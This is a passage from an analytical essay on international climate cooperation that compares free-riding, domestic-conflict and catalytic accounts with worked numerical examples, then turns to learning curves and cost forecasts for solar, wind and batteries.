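In his 2006 article *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, Barrett concluded that a treaty promoting a new technology would generally do no better than one limiting emissions. If using the technology still costs a country more than its own share of the benefit, the country has the same reason to stay out of either treaty.

The exception is a technology with strong network effects, which becomes more worthwhile to each user as others adopt it. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, models a choice between an established technology and a clean one with increasing returns. A simplified version shows how the strength of those returns affects a country's incentive to switch. Ten countries can switch, and each switch is worth 1 to every country. A country that switches alone pays 9, and its cost falls by a fixed amount for each other country that switches.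 The table shows a country's net gain or loss from switching.

| Other countries that switch | Cost falls by 0.5 for each | Cost falls by 1 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 4 | −6 | −4 |
| 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | −3.5 | 1 |

In the middle column the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, although the cost halves when everyone switches. In the right-hand column they are in a coordination game, where each wants to switch if enough others do. A treaty can then work without penalties, because countries only need assurance that the others will switch too. Shipping is one of Barrett's candidates for such a treaty. Ships could burn ammonia made with clean hydrogen instead of oil, but engines, ships and ports would all have to change, so an owner who converts a ship needs to know that ports will supply the new fuel.

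Barrett calls turning the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game "the essential need", which is very close to Hale's own idea. But he expects governments to do this jointly, through technical standards and shared research, whereas Hale relies more on scattered first movers. The table partly supports Barrett. A country that switches first loses 8, however strong the returns are, and recovers that loss only if at least eight others follow. Narita and Wagner reach a similar conclusion in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*. The network effect that makes full cooperation possible also makes countries less certain about who will adopt, and for some technologies the outcome depends entirely on what countries expect of one another.

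Solar panels, by contrast, are useful to a buyer even if the neighbours don't buy them. Hale's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that one user can benefit from alone, and Barrett's is strongest for those that many users must switch to at the same time.

### Paying for research together

Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) accepted Barrett's reasoning about adoption but reached a more hopeful conclusion when they included the research that comes before adoption. Countries that cooperate on research can make a technology cheap enough for others to adopt, and treaties become more stable.

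Suppose that each of ten countries can adopt a technology at a cost of 5, and that each adoption brings a benefit of 1 to every country. No country adopts it, because the cost exceeds its own benefit. Research costing 20 in total would cut the price to 0.9. Every country would then adopt the technology out of self-interest, and each would be better off by 9.1. No country would spend 20 to gain 9.1, and two together would gain only 18.2. Three would gain 27.3, which is more than the research costs. If exactly three agree to share the cost, the project ends if any of them leaves, so their agreement needs no outside enforcement. Barrett (2022) states the general condition that joint funding is necessary when the research costs more than any one country would gain but less than all would gain together.

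Free-riding remains a problem in this example. Each of the three funders gets about 2.4 and each of the seven others gets 9.1, so every country would rather be one of the seven. The agreement also holds only because the research has a fixed price and a known result. If a slightly smaller budget bought a slightly smaller improvement, each funder could trim its share without stopping the project.

Barrett had made a similar proposal in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, combining collective funding of basic research with standards for spreading the resulting technologies. He argued for this approach because nobody would have to enforce compliance. He did not consider it ideal, but thought national sovereignty ruled out an ideal remedy.

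### Leakage

Emission cuts in one place can raise emissions in another, an effect economists call leakage. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, describe two causes. If only some countries limit emissions, factories that make carbon-intensive goods tend to move to countries that do not. And when the countries with limits burn less fossil fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more.

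To illustrate the second effect, suppose a group of countries cuts its oil use by 9 units. For every dollar the price falls, producers supply 2 units less and other countries use 1 unit more. The price then falls by 3 dollars, so producers supply 6 units less and other countries use 3 units more, offsetting a third of the original cut. If producers sold the same quantity at any price, other countries would offset the entire cut.

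Leakage works against Hale's assumption of increasing returns, because a lower oil price makes it more expensive for latecomers to give up oil. Barrett (2022) cites an estimate by Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) that the Kyoto Protocol cut domestic emissions in the countries with targets by 7% but "has had at best no effect on world-wide emissions" once trade is taken into account. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Patt and colleagues' view that the protocol avoided substantial emissions.

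The catalytic reply is that leakage depends on how the first group makes its cuts. A tax or an emissions limit reduces demand only at home, whereas a cheap substitute for oil reduces it everywhere. Barrett's 2010 paper itself cites work by Golombek and Hoel suggesting that the spread of new technology can produce "a kind of negative leakage". If the substitute in the example also led other countries to want 6 fewer units of oil at any given price, the price would fall by 5 dollars and their oil use would fall by 1 unit instead of rising by 3. Total use would then fall by 10 units instead of 6.

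Even so, clean technology has to compete with fossil fuels that are also getting cheaper. Oil and coal producers can keep cutting prices down to the cost of extraction. Clean technology that is slightly cheaper than fossil fuel today may therefore need to become much cheaper to replace it completely.

### Pledges in the laboratory

If cheaper technology is not enough, pledge-and-review might still work through peer pressure. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 195 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute any of them. Every chip contributed, of either colour, paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, to zero at 100.

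The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a catastrophe added. When the group has contributed between 50 and 100 chips, one more red chip costs its owner €1. It returns €0.05 to the owner directly and another €0.40 on average, because it cuts the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points. The owner therefore loses money by contributing the chip, although it brings the five players a combined €2.25. Black chips represent cheap emission cuts, and red chips expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. A group that contributed all 25 of its black chips and no red ones would still be certain to suffer the loss.

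Each group set a target, then its members made pledges, and then they contributed in two stages, seeing what everyone had done at each point. In three of the four versions, members also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. In all four versions, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. It had the largest effect when it came at the end. Those groups contributed 19% more than groups without grading, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. With about ten groups in each version, however, this improvement could have arisen by chance (p = 0.112).

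A few free riders did great damage to cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups averaged 0.09 free riders each, while the six least successful averaged 1.66. Players who saw them holding back gave less in the second stage.

Students in this experiment played for real stakes only once, so they could not renew their pledges as governments do under the Paris Agreement. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment that allowed repeated pledges. In it, 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each chose how much to produce, and higher total output raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. In some versions,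 participants made new pledges every three rounds.

The best outcome for a group required each member to produce 19.2 units, while pure self-interest would lead each to produce 25.8. Participants produced an average of 23.5 units without pledges, 23.6 with them, and 24.0 when they had to pay for exceeding their pledges. Most people joined the agreements, and about nine in ten production choices stayed within the pledge, even without penalties. But only a third of the pledges were lower than the participant's earlier production, and with penalties the share was 19%, as participants avoided the penalties by promising little.

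Hale could accept all these results. Both experiments fixed the cost of cooperating, so the players faced a prisoner's dilemma throughout, and he does not claim that pledges alone can solve one. A better test of his idea would make red chips cheaper each time a player contributed one. Laboratory results on pledges vary with the experiment's design, and pledges have raised contributions in some games.

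Carbon removal points to a limit on catalytic cooperation. Buyers of solar panels got electricity even when the panels were expensive, but a country that pays to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air gets almost nothing except its own share of a slightly cooler climate. In 2010, Barrett put the cost of removal at $100–200 a tonne, when estimates of the damage a tonne does to the whole world ranged from about $7 to $85. Removal may become cheaper with use, but its cost would have to fall a very long way before countries paid for it out of self-interest. Free-riding is therefore likely to remain the main obstacle to measures with so little private benefit.

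### Climate clubs

A group of willing countries might do better to form a club that rewards its members or penalises outsiders. The club cannot withhold a more stable climate from outsiders, so Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that it use access to its markets as leverage. According to *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), he argued that a uniform tariff on countries outside the club could increase cooperation and overall welfare without greatly disrupting trade.

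The ten-country version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how such a tariff would work. Abating costs a country 5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so the inducement cost is 4. Suppose that each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. If eight other countries belong to the club, a country does at least as well by joining, because staying out would cost it 4 in tariffs. A club of nine or ten is therefore stable without any further penalty, but members of a smaller club would rather leave and pay the tariffs than abate. The club solves the free-rider problem only after somebody has assembled nine of the ten countries.

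The example also ignores that tariffs raise prices for the members' own consumers and may provoke outsiders to retaliate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agreed that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so might lack credibility and legitimacy. The European Union's carbon border charge, introduced in 2023, is milder and applies only to carbon-intensive imports. Zhu and colleagues cite a simulation by Ernst and others in which such charges reduced leakage but gave outsiders too little reason to join.

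A club could offer its members better technology instead. Zhu and colleagues model 12 regions that can join or leave a coalition as the planet warms between 2020 and 2100. Membership makes a region's economy more productive, and the effect grows with the size of the coalition. When full membership raises productivity by 1%, a coalition of nine regions, including China, the United States and the European Union, lasts until 2026 and then starts to lose members. An abrupt climate shock in 2050 brings all 12 regions into the coalition, but one leaves four years later and another in 2095. Warming increases the gains from free-riding faster than it increases the gains from cooperation.

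A larger technology benefit keeps the coalition together longer. At a rate of 5%, sharing technology sustains full membership longer than sanctions of the same size and produces higher total benefits. If all regions were identical, the two methods would attract members equally well.

We can learn little about Hale's mechanism from these results, because Zhu and colleagues assume that only coalition members get the technology, whereas cheap solar panels also reach countries outside any coalition. The model also leaves out clean-energy growth, and its shared technology raises a region's income from activities that emit carbon instead of making abatement cheaper. The model does show that technology can hold a coalition together if members can keep it to themselves, but that is hard to combine with spreading the technology as widely as possible.

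Hale suggests that catalytic progress may create the conditions for a club, and the ten-country example shows how. If technology lowered the cost of abating from 5 to 3, the inducement cost would fall from 4 to 2. With the same tariffs, a club would need five members to hold together instead of nine. Nordhaus moved towards a similar combination in 2021. According to Zhu and colleagues, he argued that deep and cost-effective cuts require both tariffs on outsiders and technology-sharing among members.

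## The case that domestic conflict matters more than free-riding

The models discussed so far mostly treat a country as a single actor with one set of costs and benefits. But a coal company, a fishing town and a solar installer in the same country want different climate policies, and the outcome depends on which of them the government listens to. Some political scientists therefore argue that climate policy fails mainly because of domestic conflict between those who gain from it and those who lose, and that free-riding between countries matters much less.

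Suppose a climate law would cost coal owners 6 and bring everyone else in the country 8, through cleaner air, new jobs and less climate damage. The country gains 2 even if no other country acts, so it has no reason to wait. But coal owners may fund election campaigns and employ voters in marginal districts. If the government gives their losses twice as much weight as other people's gains, it counts a loss of 12 against a gain of 8 and rejects the law, which would look like free-riding from abroad.

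### Do governments respond to one another?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, used quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers to review the evidence that free-riding shapes climate policy. They judged the evidence weak for such an influential theory. In the version published in 2020, they drew two predictions from the theory: governments would act when others act and hold back when others hold back, and they would do little without a formal agreement that limits free-riding. They argued that the record supports neither prediction, and that governments adopt or drop climate policies because of winners and losers at home, whatever other countries do.

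Several episodes fit this description. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before governments agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992. The European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it in 2001. Australia began charging large emitters for their carbon in 2012 and stopped in 2014, after voters replaced the government that had introduced the charge.

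American objections to Kyoto are harder to classify. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The first condition looks like a refusal to let others free-ride, and the second looks like protection for domestic industry. China and other developing countries made pledges under the Paris Agreement, but President Trump still announced that the United States would leave, which suggests that the exemption was not the main objection. However, China had promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030, and nobody could enforce the promise, so a senator could reasonably have remained worried about free-riding.

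### Owners against owners

Hale himself helped develop the domestic account. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between two groups of owners. One group owns climate-forcing assets, which contribute to warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants. The other owns climate-vulnerable assets, which lose value because of warming, such as coastal homes, fisheries and farms in dry areas. The paper counts labour as an asset, so a coal miner who would struggle to find other well-paid work belongs to the first group.

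Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, and these policies tend to reduce the value of the other group's. Colgan and colleagues assume that political power grows with the value of what a group owns. Rich owners can pay for lobbying, and governments are reluctant to damage a large industry even if it does not lobby. A carbon tax that survives for several years therefore leaves coal and oil owners with less wealth and influence, which makes the next climate law easier to pass. Blocking such a tax has the opposite effect. If neither group becomes much more powerful than the other, policy may swing back and forth.

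By their account, fossil-fuel owners in rich countries faced little organised opposition until the mid-1990s. They knew what they stood to lose, while most owners of vulnerable property did not yet see the danger. Environmental groups did most of the campaigning against them. Both sides have since mobilised. The five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, and in 2017 investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement.

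Colgan and colleagues call such politics "existential" when an actor could entirely lose something central to it. Their example is Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people whose power plants generate a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs the plants and the coal mine employs 8,000 people, and the rest of the town depends on it indirectly. Residents might accept slightly lower wages in a bargain over climate policy, but closing the mine would remove the basis of the local economy.

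Asset values do not explain every case. Norway is rich in oil but relatively supportive of climate policy, which Colgan and colleagues attribute partly to its culture and partly to the fund in which it invests its oil wealth. With enough such additions, the theory could fit almost any outcome. A fair test would measure each group's assets before a political fight and use them to predict who wins.

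The contest between the two groups is also unequal. Suppose a country produces 1% of the world's emissions. If it stopped emitting altogether, its coastal owners would avoid only about 1% of their losses from warming, while its coal owners could lose everything they have. Coastal owners have little reason to fight hard for a national law whose benefits go mostly to foreigners, so free-riding between countries weakens their side of the domestic conflict.

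### How cheap technology changes the conflict

Makers and installers of solar panels do not have this problem, because a domestic law that favours clean power brings them customers whatever happens to the climate. Hale expected early action to create such constituencies. In the asset revaluation account, they matter because each fall in cost makes clean-energy companies more valuable and fossil assets less valuable, which also shifts political power.

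The 2021 article mentions people who gain from decarbonisation but largely sets them aside. Green (2025) gives them a larger role in *Existential Politics*, where she calls them green asset owners and considers them fewer and politically weaker than fossil asset owners. She argues that net-zero targets, carbon pricing and offsets cater to fossil owners, and proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to create more green owners and constrain fossil owners.

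Cheap technology can also make fossil owners resist harder. Suppose coal owners start with assets worth 100, and each side will spend up to the amount it stands to lose or gain from a proposed law. While clean power is expensive, the government considers only a mild law, so the owners have little reason to spend. Once clean power costs about the same as coal, the government can consider closing the coal plants, and the owners will spend more to prevent the larger loss. Later, competition alone reduces the coal assets to 20, so the owners will spend no more than 20 to protect them.

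| Cost of clean power | Coal owners' loss from the law | Clean-energy firms' gain from the law |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher than coal | 10 | 1 |
| About the same as coal | 70 | 30 |
| Much lower than coal | 20 | 60 |

In this example, coal owners have seven times as much reason to fight in the middle stage as at the start. Clean-energy firms also have far more at stake than before, but coal owners can still outspend them until the last stage. A country's climate politics could therefore grow more bitter for years while solar power gets cheaper, and the country might even repeal laws it passed when they posed little threat to anyone.

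Electric utilities in the United States, for instance, have fought to limit homeowners' ability to sell solar power back to the grid. They would have had little reason to do so when hardly anyone could afford panels.

Governments can try to buy off the losers. The payment that Hale calls the inducement cost may have to go to a mining region or a power company rather than to another country. In the middle stage, clean-energy firms would gain only 30 while coal owners would lose 70, so taxpayers would have to provide the rest. Colgan and colleagues note that such bargains are hard to complete because owners who expect a better offer later have a reason to refuse the current one. They also think governments have given too little attention to compensation within countries.

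### Kennard and Schnakenberg's reply

The political scientists Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action do not imply that countries will reciprocate, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. If they are right, Aklin and Mildenberger's tests cannot show whether free-riding matters.

The worked examples in earlier sections support this reply. In the two-country prisoner's dilemma, neither country's best choice depends on what the other does. Reciprocity appears only if the countries interact repeatedly and each makes its cuts depend on the other's.

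Barrett's treaty model also predicts some abatement without a treaty. In the example with 100 countries, each abates 1 unit, because abating more would cost it more than it would gain. Each would still abate 1 unit if the others abated 50 units each.

Now suppose one country elects a government that values each unit at 2 instead of 1. The country abates 2 units, and returns to 1 if the next government restores the old valuation, much as Australia introduced and then dropped its carbon charge. Domestic politics explains every change in this country's policy. But full cooperation would require about 100 units from each country, and free-riding explains why none comes close. Both accounts can be right if domestic politics explains why policy differs between countries and over time, and free-riding explains why it falls short nearly everywhere.

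Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) did not concede in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, and their point about the burden of proof is reasonable. If a model fits both reciprocity and its absence, the record of who acted when doesn't support the model either. They had already accepted in their original article that domestic conflict and free-riding can produce the same observations. Melnick adds that scholars who focus on domestic conflict leave unanswered how other countries affect a government's decisions.

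### Telling the three accounts apart

A change of government at home does little to distinguish the three accounts, because all three allow it to change policy. The situations in the table below distinguish them better. The table simplifies each account, and most researchers would accept some mixture of the three.

| Situation | Free-riding | Domestic conflict | Catalytic cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
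| A law would benefit the country but ruin a powerful industry | The law passes | The industry blocks it | The law passes |
| Most of a measure's benefits go abroad, and no strong group opposes it | The government does little | The government acts if an influential group profits | The government does little until others have lowered the cost |
| A large emitter abandons its climate policy | Others do the same as before or more, unless their cuts depended on its cuts | Others do the same as before | Others continue, but costs fall more slowly |
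| Clean technology becomes much cheaper | Countries use it as far as it pays them to | Countries use it sooner where fossil owners are weak | Countries use it, which lowers the cost again |

Saudi Arabia's conduct is some of the best evidence for the domestic account. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but Colgan and colleagues point out that Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the UN climate panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Other countries' cuts would reduce the value of its oil. In Schelling's diagram, both of a country's payoff curves normally rise as more countries abate. If each additional country that abates saves Saudi Arabia 1 in climate damage but costs it 4 in oil revenue, its curves fall instead. It would then lose from both halves of a treaty that exchanges its cuts for other countries' cuts. Few countries depend on oil exports to this extent,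 however, so the case does little to explain why importers do not do more.

Evidence from treaties is harder to interpret. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares participating countries' emissions with a weighted average for similar non-participants. It reports no detectable effect from Kyoto or Paris, and finds that participants were mostly wealthy democracies likely to cut emissions anyway. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments act with or without a treaty, but conflicts with the substantial savings Patt and colleagues credit to Kyoto.

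The same method shows a sharp fall in emissions of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, among countries that joined the 2016 Kigali Amendment. That agreement can punish an individual country by withholding benefits, which Kyoto and Paris cannot, and the paper concludes that this targeted punishment is why the agreement succeeded. If so, free-riding is a real obstacle that a well-designed treaty can remove. But large chemical companies with substitutes to sell supported the limits, so weaker domestic opposition could also explain the success.

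Domestic conflict alone also doesn't easily explain signs that countries respond to foreign action. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries. A foreign government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. This fits Hale's first movers better than a strategy of acting only if others do, although the experiments measured public opinion, not policy. South Africa's government may also have responded to foreign action. In 2009 it pledged to bring emissions 34% below expected levels by 2020, despite resistance from Eskom, the public electricity company. Melnick cites the suggestion that similar pledges by China, India and Brazil influenced the decision. The pledge also depended on foreign finance and technology, which made it less costly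 to offer.

Comparing pledges cannot show whether American pledges led other countries to pledge more. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone calculate the ratio of the rest of the world's pledged cuts to American ones, measuring both against earlier projections. Even if that ratio is high, other countries might have pledged just as much if the United States had pledged nothing.

A stronger test would use the falling price of solar panels, which reaches many countries at about the same time. Researchers could compare countries that would save similar amounts of money by replacing coal but whose coal owners differ in political power. If free-riding is the main obstacle, these countries should switch at a similar pace, because each saves money by switching whatever the others do. If domestic conflict is the main obstacle, countries with powerful coal owners should lag, and compensating those owners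 should speed up the switch even if nothing changes abroad. If the catalytic account is right, purchases in one group of countries should also lower the price for the next group, where clean-energy firms should then begin to win political fights they used to lose.

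## How learning curves describe the cost of solar, wind and batteries

Hale assumed that early action lowers the cost of later action, but he did not specify by how much. For manufactured goods, a rule of thumb gives an estimate. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time the total number of aircraft ever built doubled, the cost of building another fell by about the same percentage. This pattern is now called Wright's law, and the percentage is called the learning rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products and technologies, including transistors, beer and solar panels.

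### Wright's law

Suppose a unit costs c₀ when producers have made x₀ units in total, and each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the learning rate L. After *n* doublings, the cost is c₀(1 − L)ⁿ. Going from x₀ to x units takes log₂(x/x₀) doublings. Writing 1 − L as 2^(−α) then gives

c(x) = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−α), with L = 1 − 2^(−α)

If α is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by about 0.8. Ten doublings cut the cost by about 89% and require cumulative production to reach about 1,000 times its starting level.

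The cost therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because each doubling takes as much new output as all previous production combined. In the earlier ten-actor example of Hale's chain, the cost fell by 1 each time an actor joined, and all ten joined. Now suppose that one unit already exists, each actor buys one more, and the cost starts at 10 and follows Wright's law with a 20% learning rate. The second actor pays 8.0, the third 7.0, the fourth 6.4 and the fifth 6.0, each less than its gain from acting. The sixth would pay 5.6 to gain 5, so the chain stops after five actors. It restarts if those five buy three more units in total, which brings the cost just below 5. Under Wright's law, the chain's progress therefore depends on how much the early actors buy as well as how many of them there are.

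### The learning investment

A technology that costs four times as much as its rival needs about 6.2 doublings to match it at a 20% learning rate. Until then, somebody has to pay more than the rival's price. The total of these excess payments is the learning investment:

learning investment = ∫ [c(x) − p] dx, from x₀ to x*

Here p is the rival's price and x* is the cumulative output at which the two costs meet.

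For example, suppose a new kind of power plant costs $4,000 per kilowatt when the world has built 1 gigawatt of it, and its rival costs $1,000 per kilowatt. At a 20% learning rate, the new plant's cost falls to the rival's when the total built reaches 74 gigawatts. Buyers pay about $103 billion for the additional 73 gigawatts. The same capacity would have cost $73 billion at the rival's price, so the learning investment is about $30 billion. The table shows how strongly this result depends on the learning rate.

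| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Cumulative output when costs meet | Learning investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 | about 9,100 GW | about $1,600 billion |
| 15% | 8.5 | 370 GW | $109 billion |
| 20% | 6.2 | 74 GW | $30 billion |
| 25% | 4.8 | 28 GW | $14 billion |

A government that expected a learning rate of 20% and got 10% would have to spend more than fifty times as much. At a 20% learning rate, if the rival's price fell by 20%, the new technology would need one more doubling of output, and the learning investment would rise from $30 billion to $51 billion. The calculation leaves out interest and assumes that further output would bring the cost down.

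### Equipment prices

Measured learning rates differ widely between solar modules, wind turbines and batteries.

| Equipment | α | Learning rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.38 | about 23% | Lafond and colleagues |
| Lithium-ion cells, 1992–2016 | about 0.32 | 20% | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | about 5% | Lafond and colleagues |

In Lafond and colleagues' data, which cover 41 years for solar modules, cumulative production grew by about 37% a year while the price fell by about 11% a year. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew even faster, by about 43% a year over 19 years, but their price fell by less than 4% a year. At wind's learning rate, a turbine that cost four times as much as a competing technology would match its price only after cumulative production had doubled 28 times, to about 300 million times its starting level.

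The figure for batteries comes from Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020). They combined 25 series of prices for lithium-ion cells, the individual units in a battery pack, and found that the price per unit of storage had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Earlier estimates of the learning rate ranged from 14% to 30%, partly because researchers had used different price series. Simple projections from the older data had cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027.

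Batteries also became smaller and lighter for the energy they hold, which matters in a phone or a car. A learning rate depends on what one counts as the product, and when Ziegler and Trancik included energy density, the rate rose from 20% to 27%.

It also depends on how much producers made before anyone kept records. Lafond and colleagues estimated this earlier output from the first recorded year's production and its later growth rate. The results can be strange for products whose output grows slowly. In their data, milk became about 2% cheaper a year while its cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year. This gives milk an α of 2.6, which implies that costs fall by 83% with each doubling, though a single doubling would take about a century. Something other than accumulated output was probably making milk cheaper, but α is calculated as if output caused the whole improvement.

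The longest regular price series for complete battery packs comes from the research firm BloombergNEF. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* reports that the average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a 93% drop after inflation.

### The cost of electricity

A cheap solar panel does not by itself make cheap electricity. Analysts usually compare power plants by their levelised cost, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, write it as

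levelised cost = (I × C + O) / Y

where I is the initial investment per kilowatt, C the share of it that investors must recover each year, O the yearly running cost and Y the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year.

In a hypothetical example, a solar farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt, including $300 for modules. Each year, investors recover 8% of the investment, running costs are another 1%, and each kilowatt produces 1.5 megawatt-hours, so the electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Halving the price of modules lowers this only to $51. Building the original farm in a sunnier place, where each kilowatt produces 2 megawatt-hours a year, lowers it to $45. If investors wanted 12% a year instead of 8%, the original farm's electricity would cost about $87.

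Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute about half of the variation in solar costs between countries to how much electricity each kilowatt of capacity produces, which depends largely on sunshine, and a quarter to the cost of capital. For wind, the cost of capital accounts for about 40% of the variation. A poor country with high interest rates may therefore pay much more for solar power than a rich one that buys the same panels.

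According to pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026), the global benchmark cost for a typical solar farm was $39 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from a little over $60 at the start of the decade. Onshore wind cost $40 and offshore wind $100. Solar's cost had risen 6% in a year, which BloombergNEF attributed to supply constraints, poorer sites and market reforms in China. The cost of a project with four hours of battery storage fell 27% to $78, from more than $180 at the start of the decade.

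Levelised cost also leaves out the cost of covering for solar and wind when the sun sets or the wind drops. Solar projects with batteries delivered electricity at an average of $57 per megawatt-hour in 2025, against $39 for a solar farm alone, and most of these batteries can supply power for hours rather than weeks. ABN AMRO's *Renewables are at crossroads* identifies crowded grids, wasted output and lower selling prices as the growing obstacles for wind and solar. Solar farms in a region all sell power during the same sunny hours, so these costs can rise as more are built, even while panels get cheaper.

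The same distinction applies to batteries. Packs for stationary storage averaged $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, but a complete storage system averaged $117, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). The system also includes equipment such as inverters, cooling and controls, whose prices may not fall as fast as cell prices.

### How well the forecasts have done

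To test Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues repeatedly took six years of data on a product, estimated its learning rate, forecast its cost in each later year and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The forecasts used actual production in those later years, which a real forecaster would not know in advance.

They then made the same forecasts with a simpler rule, which they call Moore's law: cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. Wright's law did only slightly better, because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If the total output of solar modules grows by 37% a year, it doubles every 2.2 years, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. A good fit to Wright's law therefore cannot show that rising output caused the fall in cost.

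Their work also shows how uncertain such forecasts are. For steady growth in output, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is approximately

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

where σ measures the random yearly variation in cost, τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in estimating the learning rate. For solar modules, σ is 0.145. With 40 yearly changes to learn from, a ten-year forecast of $100 has a 95% range of roughly $37 to $270. With only five, the range widens to about $21 to $470. A confident forecast for a technology that has been on sale for only a few years should therefore arouse suspicion.

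Baumgärtner and Farmer, citing 2022 work by Way and colleagues, report that the actual costs of renewables have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of real forecasts made this way. Farmer also co-wrote Lafond's and Way's papers, so these sources are not independent of one another. The main alternative, the large economic models that the UN climate panel relies on, used to overestimate future renewable costs substantially. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios from 13 such models with their own forecasts and found that 85% of the solar projections were still above the median of those forecasts. Much of the gap came from outdated starting prices. Some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already operates.

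### Why wind may reach a floor

Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar power to keep getting cheaper until at least 2050, but they expect the cost of onshore wind to level off. They reach this result by separating the cost of the main equipment from the "balance of system", which is everything else a builder pays for, such as foundations, cabling, permits and labour.

For solar farms, module costs and balance-of-system costs have both fallen by about 12% a year. For wind farms, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the balance of system has not become cheaper over almost three decades. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers repeat a standard job. Wind turbines became cheaper partly by getting larger, and larger turbines are harder to transport and erect.

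An example shows why this creates a floor. Suppose that turbines account for $22 of the cost of a megawatt-hour and everything else stays at $35. If turbines become 4% cheaper a year, their part of the cost falls to about $8 after 25 years, and the total falls from $57 to $43. After another 25 years, the total is still $38, and it cannot fall below $35 however cheap turbines become. These numbers are chosen to match Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast for wind, which is $43 in 2050 and eventually about $35. Their median forecast for solar in 2050 is $8.

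The expected contrast between solar and wind is better supported than the dollar figures. BloombergNEF's benchmark for onshore wind was already $40 in 2025, and the firm expects wind costs to fall by around 20% more by 2035, according to Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026). That would bring them to about $32, below the supposed floor. The two sets of figures use different samples and dollars of different years, and Chinese turbines cost only about a third as much as Western ones, so the results depend heavily on which projects are included. If wind farms elsewhere switched to Chinese turbines, their costs would fall faster for a time, but the installation costs would remain.

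The solar forecast assumes that costs keep falling at a steady yearly rate. Wright's law predicts a smaller fall because it ties costs to deployment, which has to slow down. If solar and wind kept growing at their current pace, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. At a 20% learning rate, costs fall by almost 11% a year when output doubles every two years, but by only about 4% a year when it doubles every five. Under plausible rates of deployment, Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for solar in 2050 rises from $8 to between $12 and $15. Solar would still be far cheaper than wind, at least before storage costs.

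### The 2026 rise in battery prices

Battery prices sometimes rise, although under Wright's law costs never do. BloombergNEF's average battery pack price rose by 5% in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, not the $108 first published, probably because of inflation. The 2026 increase was the second annual rise since the series began in 2010, after a 7% rise in 2022 that BloombergNEF's *Lithium-ion Battery Pack Prices Rise for First Time* (2022) attributed to materials, components and general inflation.

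| | Price in 2026, per kWh | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packs for stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
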